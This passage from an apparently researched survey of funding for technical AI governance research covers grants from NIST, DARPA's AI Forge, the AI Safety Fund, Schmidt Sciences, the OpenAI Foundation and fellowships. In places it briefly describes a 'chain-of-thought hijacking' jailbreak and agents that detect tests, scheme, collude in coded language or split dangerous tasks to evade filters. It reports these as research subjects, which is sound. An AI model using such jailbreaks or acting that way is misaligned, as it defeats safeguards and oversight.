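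- Alán Aspuru-Guzik's safety system for automated chemistry laboratories, which includes a recorder like an aircraft's black box
- Victoria Lemieux's project at the University of British Columbia on Indigenous communities' oversight of AI, which will test a governance model using privacy-enhancing technology

Many of the excluded projects are also useful for AI policy. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik at the University of Toronto are testing whether repeated conversations with a chatbot change voters' political attitudes. Regulators may want to know the answer, but the study uses a survey experiment and doesn't develop a technical tool. Yoshua Bengio's project is safety research. It would train AI to uncover the hidden reasons behind a model's output, and he hopes it will lead to a safeguard that monitors AI agents.

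The four clear cases received about C$490,000, assuming CIFAR divided C$1 million equally among the eight projects in the second Catalyst round. Adding all the borderline cases raises the total to about C$2 million, or half the money awarded. The courts network accounts for almost half of that increase.

### What NIST paid for before and after 2025

NIST houses the former US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate.

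The center mostly tests models itself. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and looking for backdoors in foreign systems. The center also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". Its stated tasks do not include awarding research grants, and the grants to outsiders have come from other parts of NIST.

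Before the 2025 change, the NIST grant that most clearly funded technical AI governance was $6 million for a center on AI measurement at Carnegie Mellon University. The university announced it in September 2024. The center was to develop metrics, evaluation procedures and tools for testing AI systems, so nearly all of its work counts as assessment.

In December 2025 NIST announced two AI centers to be operated by MITRE, a non-profit organisation. One is for improving productivity in American manufacturing and the other is for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberthreats (MITRE, 2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST, MITRE Partner on $20m AI Centers For Manufacturing and Cybersecurity* puts the investment at $20 million. NIST wanted the centers to develop and evaluate technology, partly to reduce "risks from reliance on insecure AI". Evaluations for that purpose would count as technical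 AI governance, but helping factories adopt AI would not. The $20 million covers both centers, and the part of it that should count toward a total is unknown.

The two announcements suggest that NIST's priorities moved from measurement towards competitiveness and adoption. A consortium that NIST runs also now focuses on "AI innovation and adoption", though its six task groups still work on measuring and evaluating AI. But two large awards are not much evidence of a trend, and the Carnegie Mellon money came from NIST's general program for measurement science, not from the safety institute. That program continued after the institute was renamed. NIST amended the program's call in June 2026, kept it open until 15 September and expected to make 300 awards across all fields, so an AI project would compete with proposals from many other sciences. The call gives no total budget.

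The center also supports outside work without paying for it. It has signed a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined, the privacy software organisation. Under such agreements, a federal laboratory can give its partner staff, equipment and expertise but not money, so this one adds nothing to a funding total. OpenMined may still gain a government user for its software, which could be worth more to it than a small grant.

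Congress set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work in the 2026 financial year. Of this, "up to" $10 million was to expand NIST's AI work through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding for the following year, describes the $10 million as already allocated to the center. But "up to" sets a maximum and does not guarantee the center any money. Both amounts can pay for NIST's own staff and laboratories. The American center's funding is small beside that of its British counterpart, which was promised an extra £120 million in October 2026.

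### AI Forge

AI Forge could become a much larger source of money for outside researchers. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian science, developed it with NIST's center. NSF says the program is for problems that matter to national security but that companies neglect because the solutions have no immediate commercial use.

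In January 2026 the agencies held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence bodies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the report that followed, sets out 15 research challenges in three groups: interpretability (making AI systems' behaviour understandable to people), control, and robustness against deliberate attack. The agencies plan to revise the challenges every six months.

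Only American universities and military academies can lead a project. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, with a summary of up to five pages. Riverside Research, which administers the program, passes the proposals to a governing council. The council invites some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Projects last 12 months and end with a demonstration to the council. *About AI Forge*, a guide from GovSignals, the company that operates the program's website, adds that the lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least a fifth of their time on the project.

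In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, DARPA program manager Matthew Marge told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle capped each project's budget at $1.5 million, including overheads. The program provides computing and access to leading models on top of that, with no fixed limit on how much computing a project can request. This could be very valuable to a university group, since testing the most capable models is expensive and many academics have little access to them.

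Recipients should release their results under licences that let anyone reuse them. A regulator or an independent auditor could then adopt a tool that a university built for the military.

### Which AI Forge challenges are governance work?

Four of the 15 challenges clearly fit the survey's definition.

| Challenge | Aim | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| AI provenance | A verifiable record of where a system's parts came from and what has changed | Verification |
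| Predictive evaluation | Tests whose results predict how an agent will perform in real use | Assessment |
| Benchmarking for robustness | Shared measures of resistance to attack that can support certification | Assessment and operationalization |
| Black-box analysis of long failures | Finding the cause of a failure without seeing inside the model | Assessment |

**Provenance.** A military office that receives an updated AI system needs to know what it is about to run. A cryptographic signature can show that nobody has altered the files since the supplier signed them. A registry can record which base model, data and software went into the system, including parts that another AI agent wrote. Engineers can then run the same tests on the old and new versions and compare their behaviour, which DARPA calls "diff testing". These steps would make it easier to hold a supplier to its claims. A signature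 does not show that the supplier's training data was sound or that the registry entry was accurate, so an auditor would still need a way to check both.

**Predictive evaluation.** Fixed test questions can leak into a model's training data, and a capable agent may notice it is being tested and behave differently. DARPA wants tests that change as models improve and interfere with the agent's surroundings while it works. For example, a tester might let an agent plan a delivery route, then close a road or feed it false information to see whether it adapts, stops or violates its instructions. The researchers would also estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures, a problem similar to the one Jiang is studying in Canada.

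The benchmarking challenge is to develop measures that officials could rely on when deciding whether to authorise a system. A model that resists a list of known attacks may fail when the attacker learns from each attempt, so the tests must include attackers who adapt. They must also be repeatable, so that two laboratories testing the same system reach similar conclusions.

An AI agent may fail after hundreds of steps because of something it read near the start. Investigators would need a reliable record of its interactions and a way to test possible causes, for instance by rerunning the task without the document they suspect. Black-box methods, which need no access to the model's internals, would be particularly useful to outside accident investigators because developers rarely share their models' weights.

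Another three challenges, all in the interpretability group, are borderline. They concern predicting a model's behaviour from its internal mechanisms, tracing an agent's decisions and evaluating AI that does scientific research. Each could help an auditor, but DARPA presents the first two mainly as a way to help the system's operators. The remaining eight challenges, such as building secure sandboxes to contain AI agents and defending models against corrupted training data, fall outside the definition because they would directly make systems safer or more robust.

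AI Forge helps the military decide which systems to buy and use. One could reasonably object to counting this funding as governance research, since a buyer's quality checks are not the same as public oversight, but a regulator could use the same test as a general to judge whether to trust an agent. The stronger concern is that leading AI companies helped select the challenges. On its *AI Forge* web page, DARPA says taking part will help them "shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI. The companies know where current tests fail, but they also have an interest in how demanding future tests will be.

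### Has AI Forge made any awards?

AI Forge does not appear to have announced any awards by late November 2026. Nearly 130 universities responded to the first request for information, which closed on 22 June. The first funding cycle had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, but the program's website still showed no active projects. DARPA's web page listed no winners in late October either. Contract negotiations come after selection, so the council may have chosen teams without announcing them.

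If the program funds ten projects at the $1.5 million cap, it will spend $15 million, more than the maximum NIST's center could receive from Congress for 2026. Splitting that money equally among the 15 original challenges would put $4 million into the four that clearly count as governance. This is only an illustration, since the number of awards and their subjects are unknown.

The second cycle puts more emphasis on governance. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges and a new group called AI assurance. One assurance challenge is to verify scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts. The other is to keep justifying trust in a system as its mission and surroundings change. Regulators face the same problem, because a certificate issued before deployment can become misleading after the system is updated or its use changes.

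### Why the European Union uses tenders

A grant supports research that the recipient has proposed, while a tender invites suppliers to bid for work that the buyer has specified. The US agency NIST says in its call for measurement science that a grant is "not the correct funding vehicle" when the main purpose is to provide products or services for the federal government's own use.

The EU's AI Office needs technical help to enforce the AI Act, and a tender suits that need better than a grant. Suppose the office wants to know by March whether a certain model can carry out cyberattacks. A laboratory given a grant to study such tests might pursue a question it finds more interesting or finish too late. A tender lets the office specify the test, the deadline and the form of the results, and refuse payment if the contractor does not deliver. The office can also keep the test secret so that developers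 cannot train their models to pass it.

One drawback of tenders is that the buyer has to know what to ask for. Nobody could have written a precise specification for a FlexHEG in 2024, when the basic design was still uncertain. Tenders also favour organisations that can prepare formal bids and accept contractual deadlines, which may exclude small research groups with good ideas.

Tenders also make research funding harder to count, because one tender can include both research and routine testing. Developing a new way of evaluating models is clearly technical AI governance research, while running an existing test every month helps enforce the law but involves little research. The price of a contract is therefore an upper limit on the research funding it provides.

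Funding for joint programs may be counted twice, because a government's contribution may also appear in its national budget. In November 2024 the international network of AI safety institutes announced joint funding for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Work on detecting or labelling such content would fit the survey's definition. The Canadian and American sums leave out the AI Office's contracts, most of the network's money and public programs in Asia, so they understate what governments outside Britain have spent.

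## What have AI companies and science foundations paid for?

AI companies have supported outside research on technical AI governance mostly through joint funds with charities. The best documented is the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 with over $10 million. Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, has run programs of similar size, and in 2026 the OpenAI Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia promised far larger sums. All of these programs belong in the overlapping class. They also create a possible conflict of interest, because companies are helping to pay for tests that regulators may one day use to judge them.

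### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The other donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn, who later gave the most to the FlexHEG round. The companies had promised the White House the same year to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems, and the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes the fund as part of keeping that promise. The fund's main purpose was to develop new evaluations and ways of "red-teaming" models, which means attacking them to find dangerous abilities or flaws.

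The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, managed the AI Safety Fund. For the first round, in April 2024, it approached researchers directly instead of holding an open competition. Grants could pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This made the research easier to arrange, since anyone can buy access to a deployed model, but it excluded unreleased models, which a regulator might most want to examine.

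Open calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content followed in late 2024. The cybersecurity call, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), ran from 18 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. Universities, non-profits, independent researchers and mission-driven companies could apply.

Among other projects, the fund wanted "uplift studies", which measure how much an AI model adds to what people can already do. Suppose 100 novices attempt a simulated cyberattack with a search engine and 10 succeed, while 30 of another 100 succeed with a model's help. The model has tripled the success rate. A benchmark score alone could not show this, because a model may answer hard questions about hacking and still be little help to a beginner. The fund asked for participants with realistic skills and for several comparison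 groups, such as people with an expert coach.

In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grantees from these calls, chosen from over 100 proposals. They had received more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $450,000 each. The table applies the survey's definition to the project titles in the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

| Recipient | Subject | Technical AI governance? |
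|---|---|---|
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity risks | Clear |
| FAR.AI | Measuring the "safety-adversary gap" in language models | Clear |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments | Clear |
| Morgan State University | People's performance in cybersecurity with and without AI | Clear |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and an uplift study | Clear |
| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm | Clear |
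| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers | Clear |
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents | Borderline |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | Borderline |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of agents | Borderline |
| California Institute of Technology | Detecting biological threats that imitate proteins | No |

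If the grants were equal in size, the seven clear cases received about $3.2 million, or $4.5 million with the borderline cases. This is a much larger share than in the British systemic grants or the Canadian program. But all seven clear cases are assessment work. None would verify a developer's claim about its training, protect model weights or locate a chip. No title concerns synthetic content, although the fund had issued a call on it.

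The Frontier Model Forum has managed its AI Safety Fund directly since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. The Forum gives no figure for the first round, so the balance is unclear, but probably below $5 million.

### Schmidt Sciences and the science of testing

In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024, announced $10 million for 27 projects on methods for testing and evaluating large language models, an average of about $370,000 each. According to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), the Center for AI Safety provided computing power and OpenAI provided access to its models. The recipients included Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who sits on OpenAI's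 board, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, a critic of exaggerated claims about AI.

The foundation offered much larger grants in its 2026 call, Science of Trustworthy AI. Researchers could apply for up to $1 million, or for $1 million to $5 million and sometimes more, over one to three years. The foundation preferred the larger projects, especially collaborations between several laboratories, and limited overheads to 10%. Applications closed on 17 May.

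The call had three aims. The first was to explain and forecast why models learn goals that go wrong under pressure or in unfamiliar settings. This is mostly safety research. The second was to develop better measurements and interventions, which is partly governance work. The third was to study how to oversee AI systems whose work people cannot check directly, and the risks of many agents interacting.

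The call's standard for tests was its most useful feature for governance. Schmidt Sciences warned that it would mark down benchmark proposals that lacked a "credible validity argument". A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is named for. For example, an honesty test made up of trivia questions may mainly measure knowledge. A test has predictive validity if its results match what the model later does in use. The foundation also asked whether a test's results would still be meaningful after developers had trained their models to do well on it. A regulator who sets a legal threshold needs a test with all three properties, and many published benchmarks have none of them.

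Decisions were due in summer 2026, but Schmidt Sciences does not appear to have announced any awards.

### The call on interacting agents

In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that studies cooperation between AI systems, launched a fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm. The partners want research on large numbers of agents that belong to different people or companies, because agents that are safe separately may not be safe together. For example, several agents could each do one harmless-looking part of a dangerous task without triggering any agent's safety filter.

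The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* sets two sizes of grant, up to $300,000 and $300,000 to $1 million, each for one or two years. Schmidt Sciences manages the process.

Schmidt Sciences' agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, has four parts: realistic test environments, the basic science of agent networks, agent infrastructure, and oversight. The last two contain most of the governance work.

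One infrastructure topic is how to identify agents. A regulator could suspend a fraudulent trader's licence, but suspending an AI agent is harder because its owner can copy it, modify it or merge it with another agent. Researchers would have to work out whether suspending one agent's identifier should also stop its copies, and how other services would learn of the suspension. The funders also want ways for an agent to prove what it has permission to do without revealing commercial secrets, and ways to trace an output to the agent that produced it.

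Oversight includes detecting collusion. If several companies' pricing agents start raising prices together, investigators may see only some of their messages, and the agents may have developed their own coded language. The funders want tools that can work with partial records and trace the collusion back through the chain of agents. They also list limits on agents' speed and "circuit breakers", which were a goal of Britain's earlier systemic grants too.

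The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* gave autumn 2026 as the expected date for awards, but the partners do not appear to have named any recipients yet. The call excludes purely policy-oriented work, commercial products, and solutions in which one company controls every agent. If its four parts received equal amounts, infrastructure and oversight would together get $5 million.

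### The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has the money to outspend all of these programs. In June 2026, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". He listed four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. Under model safety, he called for independent institutions to evaluate models and public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely, both of which are technical AI governance.

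The foundation has not published how it will divide the $130 million. An equal split would give model safety about $32 million, but that area also includes alignment research. The foundation had promised to name the recipients soon, but on 1 October the June statement was still the latest news on resilience on its home page, so the $130 million is still only planned funding.

That same day the OpenAI Foundation named all 163 recipients of another $50 million. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes unrestricted grants to American community services, arts organisations and local news outlets that are exploring uses of AI. These grants may help people use AI or have a say in it, but they do not fund ways to inspect it.

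OpenAI itself also makes small grants. In August 2026 it awarded $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, to 14 projects chosen from more than 400 applicants. Most of the projects concern jobs, taxes and public services. The one most clearly about governance in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) is from the Institute for Security and Technology, which will define signs that an AI system is improving itself without control, classify such incidents and propose when companies should alert governments. If the 14 projects split the cash equally, each would get about $71,000 for six months' work.

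### Nvidia's offer of computing

Nvidia announced in October 2026 that it would give $250 million worth of computing to British AI safety and security research over five years. UK-based cloud companies that use Nvidia's chips will supply the computing, but Nvidia had not yet chosen the companies or agreed terms with them, according to *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026). Some of the computing will go to groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London, but most will go to other British researchers.

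A total of cash grants should exclude computing, because computing cannot pay an engineer's salary and its value depends on the price Nvidia assigns to it. The planned work covers secure agents, the security of open models and threat mitigation, and will use Nvidia's own software and designs. It does not include checks on chips, the part of AI governance that affects Nvidia most directly.

### What other foundations chose

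In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced $500 million over five years for democracy, education, work, culture and security. The $100 million it plans to spend each year is about ten times the AI Safety Fund's whole budget. The Packard Foundation supports both the coalition and the fund. Much of the coalition's agenda concerns who decides how society uses AI, which is AI governance in the ordinary sense, but little of it is about technical tools.

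### Can companies fairly pay for the tools that judge them?

Companies that sell AI also hold most of the information needed to study it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that industry funding is more worrying in this field than in most sciences, because the same industry controls the data, pays many of the researchers and might face regulation based on the results.

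Other fields show that the worry is reasonable. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review of nutrition studies in which those fully funded by industry were seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as those with no industry money. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a finding that a soft drink is harmful can only hurt its maker, while a finding that a model is very good at hacking may alarm regulators but also impress customers. An AI company would probably most want to avoid findings that its safeguards fail or its public claims are false.

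AI company money can also arrive indirectly, through employees. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took no revenue from AI companies themselves in 2025, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees. These donations were unrestricted, and Transluce refuses any funding that gives a donor editorial control. The policy also treats the OpenAI Foundation as part of an AI developer, so a resilience grant from the foundation would count as company money.

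Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes a wider pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust an environmental inspector with the same ties to oil companies. By this argument, much of the philanthropic money in the field is not fully independent either. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next large increase in such giving depends on AI companies going public, which gives future donors and recipients a stake in high share prices.

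#### How well do the safeguards work?

The AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project and the call on interacting agents all pool money from several donors. Pooling makes it harder for one company to punish a critic or protect its own product, but it does little to counter interests the companies share, such as avoiding expensive regulation.

Independent managers and outside reviewers somewhat reduce donors' control over grant decisions. The AI Safety Fund's 2024 call for proposals included a conflict-of-interest policy and a statement that criticism of its donors would not rule out a grant. But its advisory committee included experts from AI companies, and after Meridian closed, the companies' own association managed the fund. The policy may still apply, but rejected applicants now have more reason to doubt it. Schmidt Sciences uses external reviewers alongside its staff. These reviewers can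 improve the choice among proposals, but only after the funder has set the agenda.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, has also written a standard for its own members, AEF-1, that requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman shows that the standard covers evaluators who currently work for the developer, but not those who recently left or are discussing a job there. One evaluator in a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR, another non-profit evaluator, was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but it could correctly answer "no" to the standard's question about employment. Medical and scientific journals commonly ask about conflicts from the past few years, and the forum could easily adopt the same rule.

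#### Has company money changed what researchers study?

The evidence that grants change what outside researchers study is suggestive at best. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined generative AI papers from 2020 to March 2025, including 1,527 from companies, which had been cited about 78 times each on average. The companies' influence on safety research was greatest in alignment and in testing and evaluation, which address a model before release. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that companies paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. But companies' own staff wrote most of these papers, so the findings show what companies prefer to study rather than how grants affect other researchers.

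The AI Safety Fund's grants fit the same preference, since all seven of its projects that are clearly about governance are assessments. But Britain's systemic grants also favored assessments without company money, and Open Philanthropy devoted a call for proposals to evaluations. Researchers may propose tests simply because they can run them on any model they can buy access to. Company-backed and independent funders differed more on hardware. Independent philanthropies paid for tamper-resistant enclosures and compliance processors, while none of the company-backed programs with published awards did.

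The call on interacting agents is the clearest example of a company helping to set an agenda. One of the three papers that inspired it came from Google DeepMind. The funders criticise current agent communication systems, including A2A, which Google launched, for putting usefulness before security. They still prefer research that strengthens these systems to research that would replace them. This preference suits Google, but it also has a sensible practical reason, since users are already becoming locked in.

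Companies may have more influence through access than through grants. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, and wanted time to fix problems before the assessors published (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). Its chief executive had promised them "employee-like access", but the access was much narrower when OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors in November. A researcher told NPR that none could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed free to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

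Evaluators with such ties can still publish uncomfortable results. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that AI was considerably speeding up the company's development of new models, and the report led to calls for regulation. METR could reach that finding only because Anthropic let it see internal data, and a company that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the evaluator back.

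## How are university groups and new researchers supported?

Many of the programs above fund one project at a time. Funders also support people more generally, by paying universities to set up centres with their own students and staff, and by paying for fellowships in which newcomers do supervised research. The largest known grant to a university centre for technical AI governance went to Oxford in 2025. The main fellowships last two to three months and take place mostly in Berkeley, London and Cambridge.

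### Oxford's doctoral program

In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555 (about $5.4 million) over four years for a technical AI governance program at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*. The grant supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. All of it is dedicated funding, and it is larger than the entire FlexHEG round.

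The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Technical AI Governance Programme* describes training and research in the area as "chronically underdeveloped". To address this, the program gives each doctoral student two supervisors, one from engineering or computer science and one from governance, policy or law. A student designing a private way to audit models can ask the first whether the cryptography is sound and the second whether a regulator could use the result. Students also get their own computing budget, according to the initiative's *Why TAIG?*, and can choose from a list of priority topics that includes compute governance, auditing, evaluations and technical standards.

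The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Studentship Structure* describes two routes into its doctoral program. Applicants can propose their own project to one of two departments, or they can join a doctoral training centre in autonomous systems, take a year of technical courses and then be matched with a governance project. The program welcomed seven new doctoral students in November 2025, according to the Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025). The wider Initiative also hired two postdoctoral researchers from outside the field, one with a doctorate on random graphs and the other on quantum networks.

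The Initiative's publications vary in how technical they are. Its report on verifying international agreements is clearly technical AI governance. So is a 2025 paper on "chain-of-thought hijacking", a way to get round the safeguards of models that reason step by step before answering. The researchers hid a harmful request behind a long series of harmless puzzles, which worked at least 94% of the time on each of four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The result suggests that longer reasoning is not a reliable safeguard, though many people had expected it to make models better at refusing. Other papers, such as one on unequal access to AI agents, are closer to social science. The Initiative existed before the grant, so not all of this work can be credited to Open Philanthropy's money.

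Oxford has also set up a Hardware AI Governance Lab, which plans to turn policy ideas into chip designs and then early prototypes. It expected to release its first design in late 2026, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*. The lab's funder and budget are not public.

### Fellowships for new researchers

Four fellowships offer training in technical AI governance. MATS, a non-profit, trains researchers in AI safety and related fields. ERA, a research organisation in Cambridge, has a separate track for technical AI governance. GovAI lets fellows choose any topic in AI governance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, ran a fellowship through its Technical Governance Team, which studies how countries could verify an agreement to halt the development of more dangerous AI.

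The table gives the terms of four programs. MATS announced its terms for winter 2027, GovAI's come from *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, ERA's come from *About the Fellowship*, and MIRI's, for its 2026 program, come from *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025).

| Program | Place and length | Pay | Technical AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Berkeley or London, 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Projects within broader tracks |
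| GovAI | London, three months | £12,000, plus help with travel | One possible subject |
| ERA | Cambridge, 10 weeks | £10,000, plus travel and some meals | A separate track |
| MIRI | Mostly remote, 8 weeks | $1,200 a week | About half of the example projects |

GovAI and ERA both pay fellows about £1,000 a week. MATS gives fellows on technical projects a stipend and up to $16,000 of computing a month, which is more than twice the stipend. The computing matters for research on evaluations because running many tests on a leading model is expensive.

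MIRI's program had the narrowest focus, but not all of its projects were technical. Of the eight example projects Brewer and Barnett listed, four were engineering questions, such as how to limit the connections between groups of chips so that nobody could combine them into a larger cluster. The other four were legal or political questions, such as what powers an American president has to halt AI development. One of the program's main aims was to find full-time staff for MIRI's own team. After running it in summer 2026, MIRI said in its *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI* that it did not plan another in the near future.

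MATS had a separate technical governance track in summer 2026 but no longer does. The subject now falls mainly under a policy track, which includes projects on data centre inspections, verification and auditing, according to MATS's *Policy and Governance*. MATS's *Systems Security* covers related work on verification protocols.

Applicants far outnumber places. *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, an unsigned MATS analysis of its selection process, reports that about 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers. It gives two figures for the number of applicants to the technical governance track, about 250 and 373. Mentors put only 25 of the 373 on their lists of preferred candidates, and some of those 25 may have been chosen for other subjects.

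The supply of mentors is one limit on the number of places. Mauricio Baker, who leads the MATS project on verification, works at RAND and is one of the seven doctoral students who joined Oxford's program in 2025. Aidan O'Gara, another Oxford doctoral student, also mentors MATS fellows in the subject, according to MATS. Both have relevant experience, but a more established field would have more senior researchers as mentors.

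Engineers can also take shorter courses. The Hardware Assurance Programme brought 20 people to Cambridge for six days in 2026 to work on tamper-evident enclosures and other ways to verify AI chips. Participants received £1,500 and could seek up to $10,000 to continue their projects, according to the jobs site *Opportunities Board*. ERA runs a longer residency on AI security, where research managers help participants plan hardware verification projects. The FlexHEG and Longview programs needed hardware specialists, most of whom had never worked on AI governance, and such courses could help with that problem.

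### Who pays for the fellowships, and where do fellows go?

Open Philanthropy has paid for at least part of three of the four programs. It recommended £1,876,458 (about $2.3 million) to ERA for two fellowship programs and a conference on technical AI governance, according to Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025*. It also recommended $660,000 to MATS for research projects in its winter 2024–25 program. GovAI can also use its general support from Open Philanthropy for fellowships. MIRI named no outside funder in its announcement.

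Only part of this money counts as funding for technical AI governance. If ERA split its grant equally among its three current tracks, technical AI governance would have received about $780,000. This estimate is rough because the number of fellows on each track is not public and the conference was entirely about technical AI governance.

MATS says 75% of the fellows who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. This figure covers every subject MATS teaches, and it doesn't show how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. Some may well have, since MATS accepts only about one applicant in 18. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would provide better evidence of the program's effect.

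ERA has supported more than 200 fellows, and its *Alumni outcomes* names some who went on to work on risks from AI. Three are at the UK AI Security Institute. Gabriel Mukobi, whose master's degree the Long-Term Future Fund helped pay for, went to the US AI Safety Institute. Peter Barnett joined MIRI and later helped launch its fellowship. These examples show that fellows can move into the field's main institutions, but ERA selected the examples, and before 2024 its fellowship also covered subjects such as nuclear security and climate change. GovAI lists governments, AI companies and think tanks that have hired its alumni, but gives no numbers.

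### Coefficient Giving's capacity-building grants

The grant to ERA came from Coefficient Giving's work on "capacity building", which means getting more people to work on a problem and helping them do it well. The call for proposals covers training, conferences, local groups, books, videos, career advice and shared offices. Individuals and organisations can apply, including for part-time projects, and Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, said it expected to make most decisions within eight weeks. It had already funded several training programs in alignment, and thought compute governance and security for advanced models might be relatively neglected.

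The call is in the overlapping class because it covers all work on risks from advanced AI. One example is a pair of grants totalling $380,800 for a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago, according to Longterm Wiki, a website that copies funders' grant records. The fellowship covers AI and other threats to humanity's survival, so technical governance is probably a small part of it.

University groups can use the capacity-building call to pay for teaching or events, but it is unlikely to cover a laboratory's general research. Open Philanthropy preferred that applicants use its governance call if their work fitted both calls. The capacity-building call outlasted the governance call and was still open in March 2026, according to TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), a summary of a funding seminar at Ohio State University.

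### Where the field publishes

The field's main academic meeting is a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest AI conferences. The first took place in Vancouver on 19 July 2025. *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, Soder and colleagues, 2025) lists eight organisers, including Reuel and Bucknall, who led the 2024 survey of the field. The workshop accepted 64 of 80 submissions as posters and had eight short talks.

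Open Philanthropy gave the workshop $12,545 through its governance call, according to Longterm Wiki's *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop*. That is less than $200 per accepted paper and far less than the call's usual grants.

A second workshop followed in Seoul in July 2026. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six papers there by its Technical Governance Team. The best paper award went to a paper by Naci Cankaya on a problem in checking what a data centre has run. An inspector could repeat some of the work on a trusted machine and compare the results, but AI chips often give slightly different results for the same calculation.

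The differences come largely from rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but do far more additions, and the order of those additions depends on how the developer set up the system.

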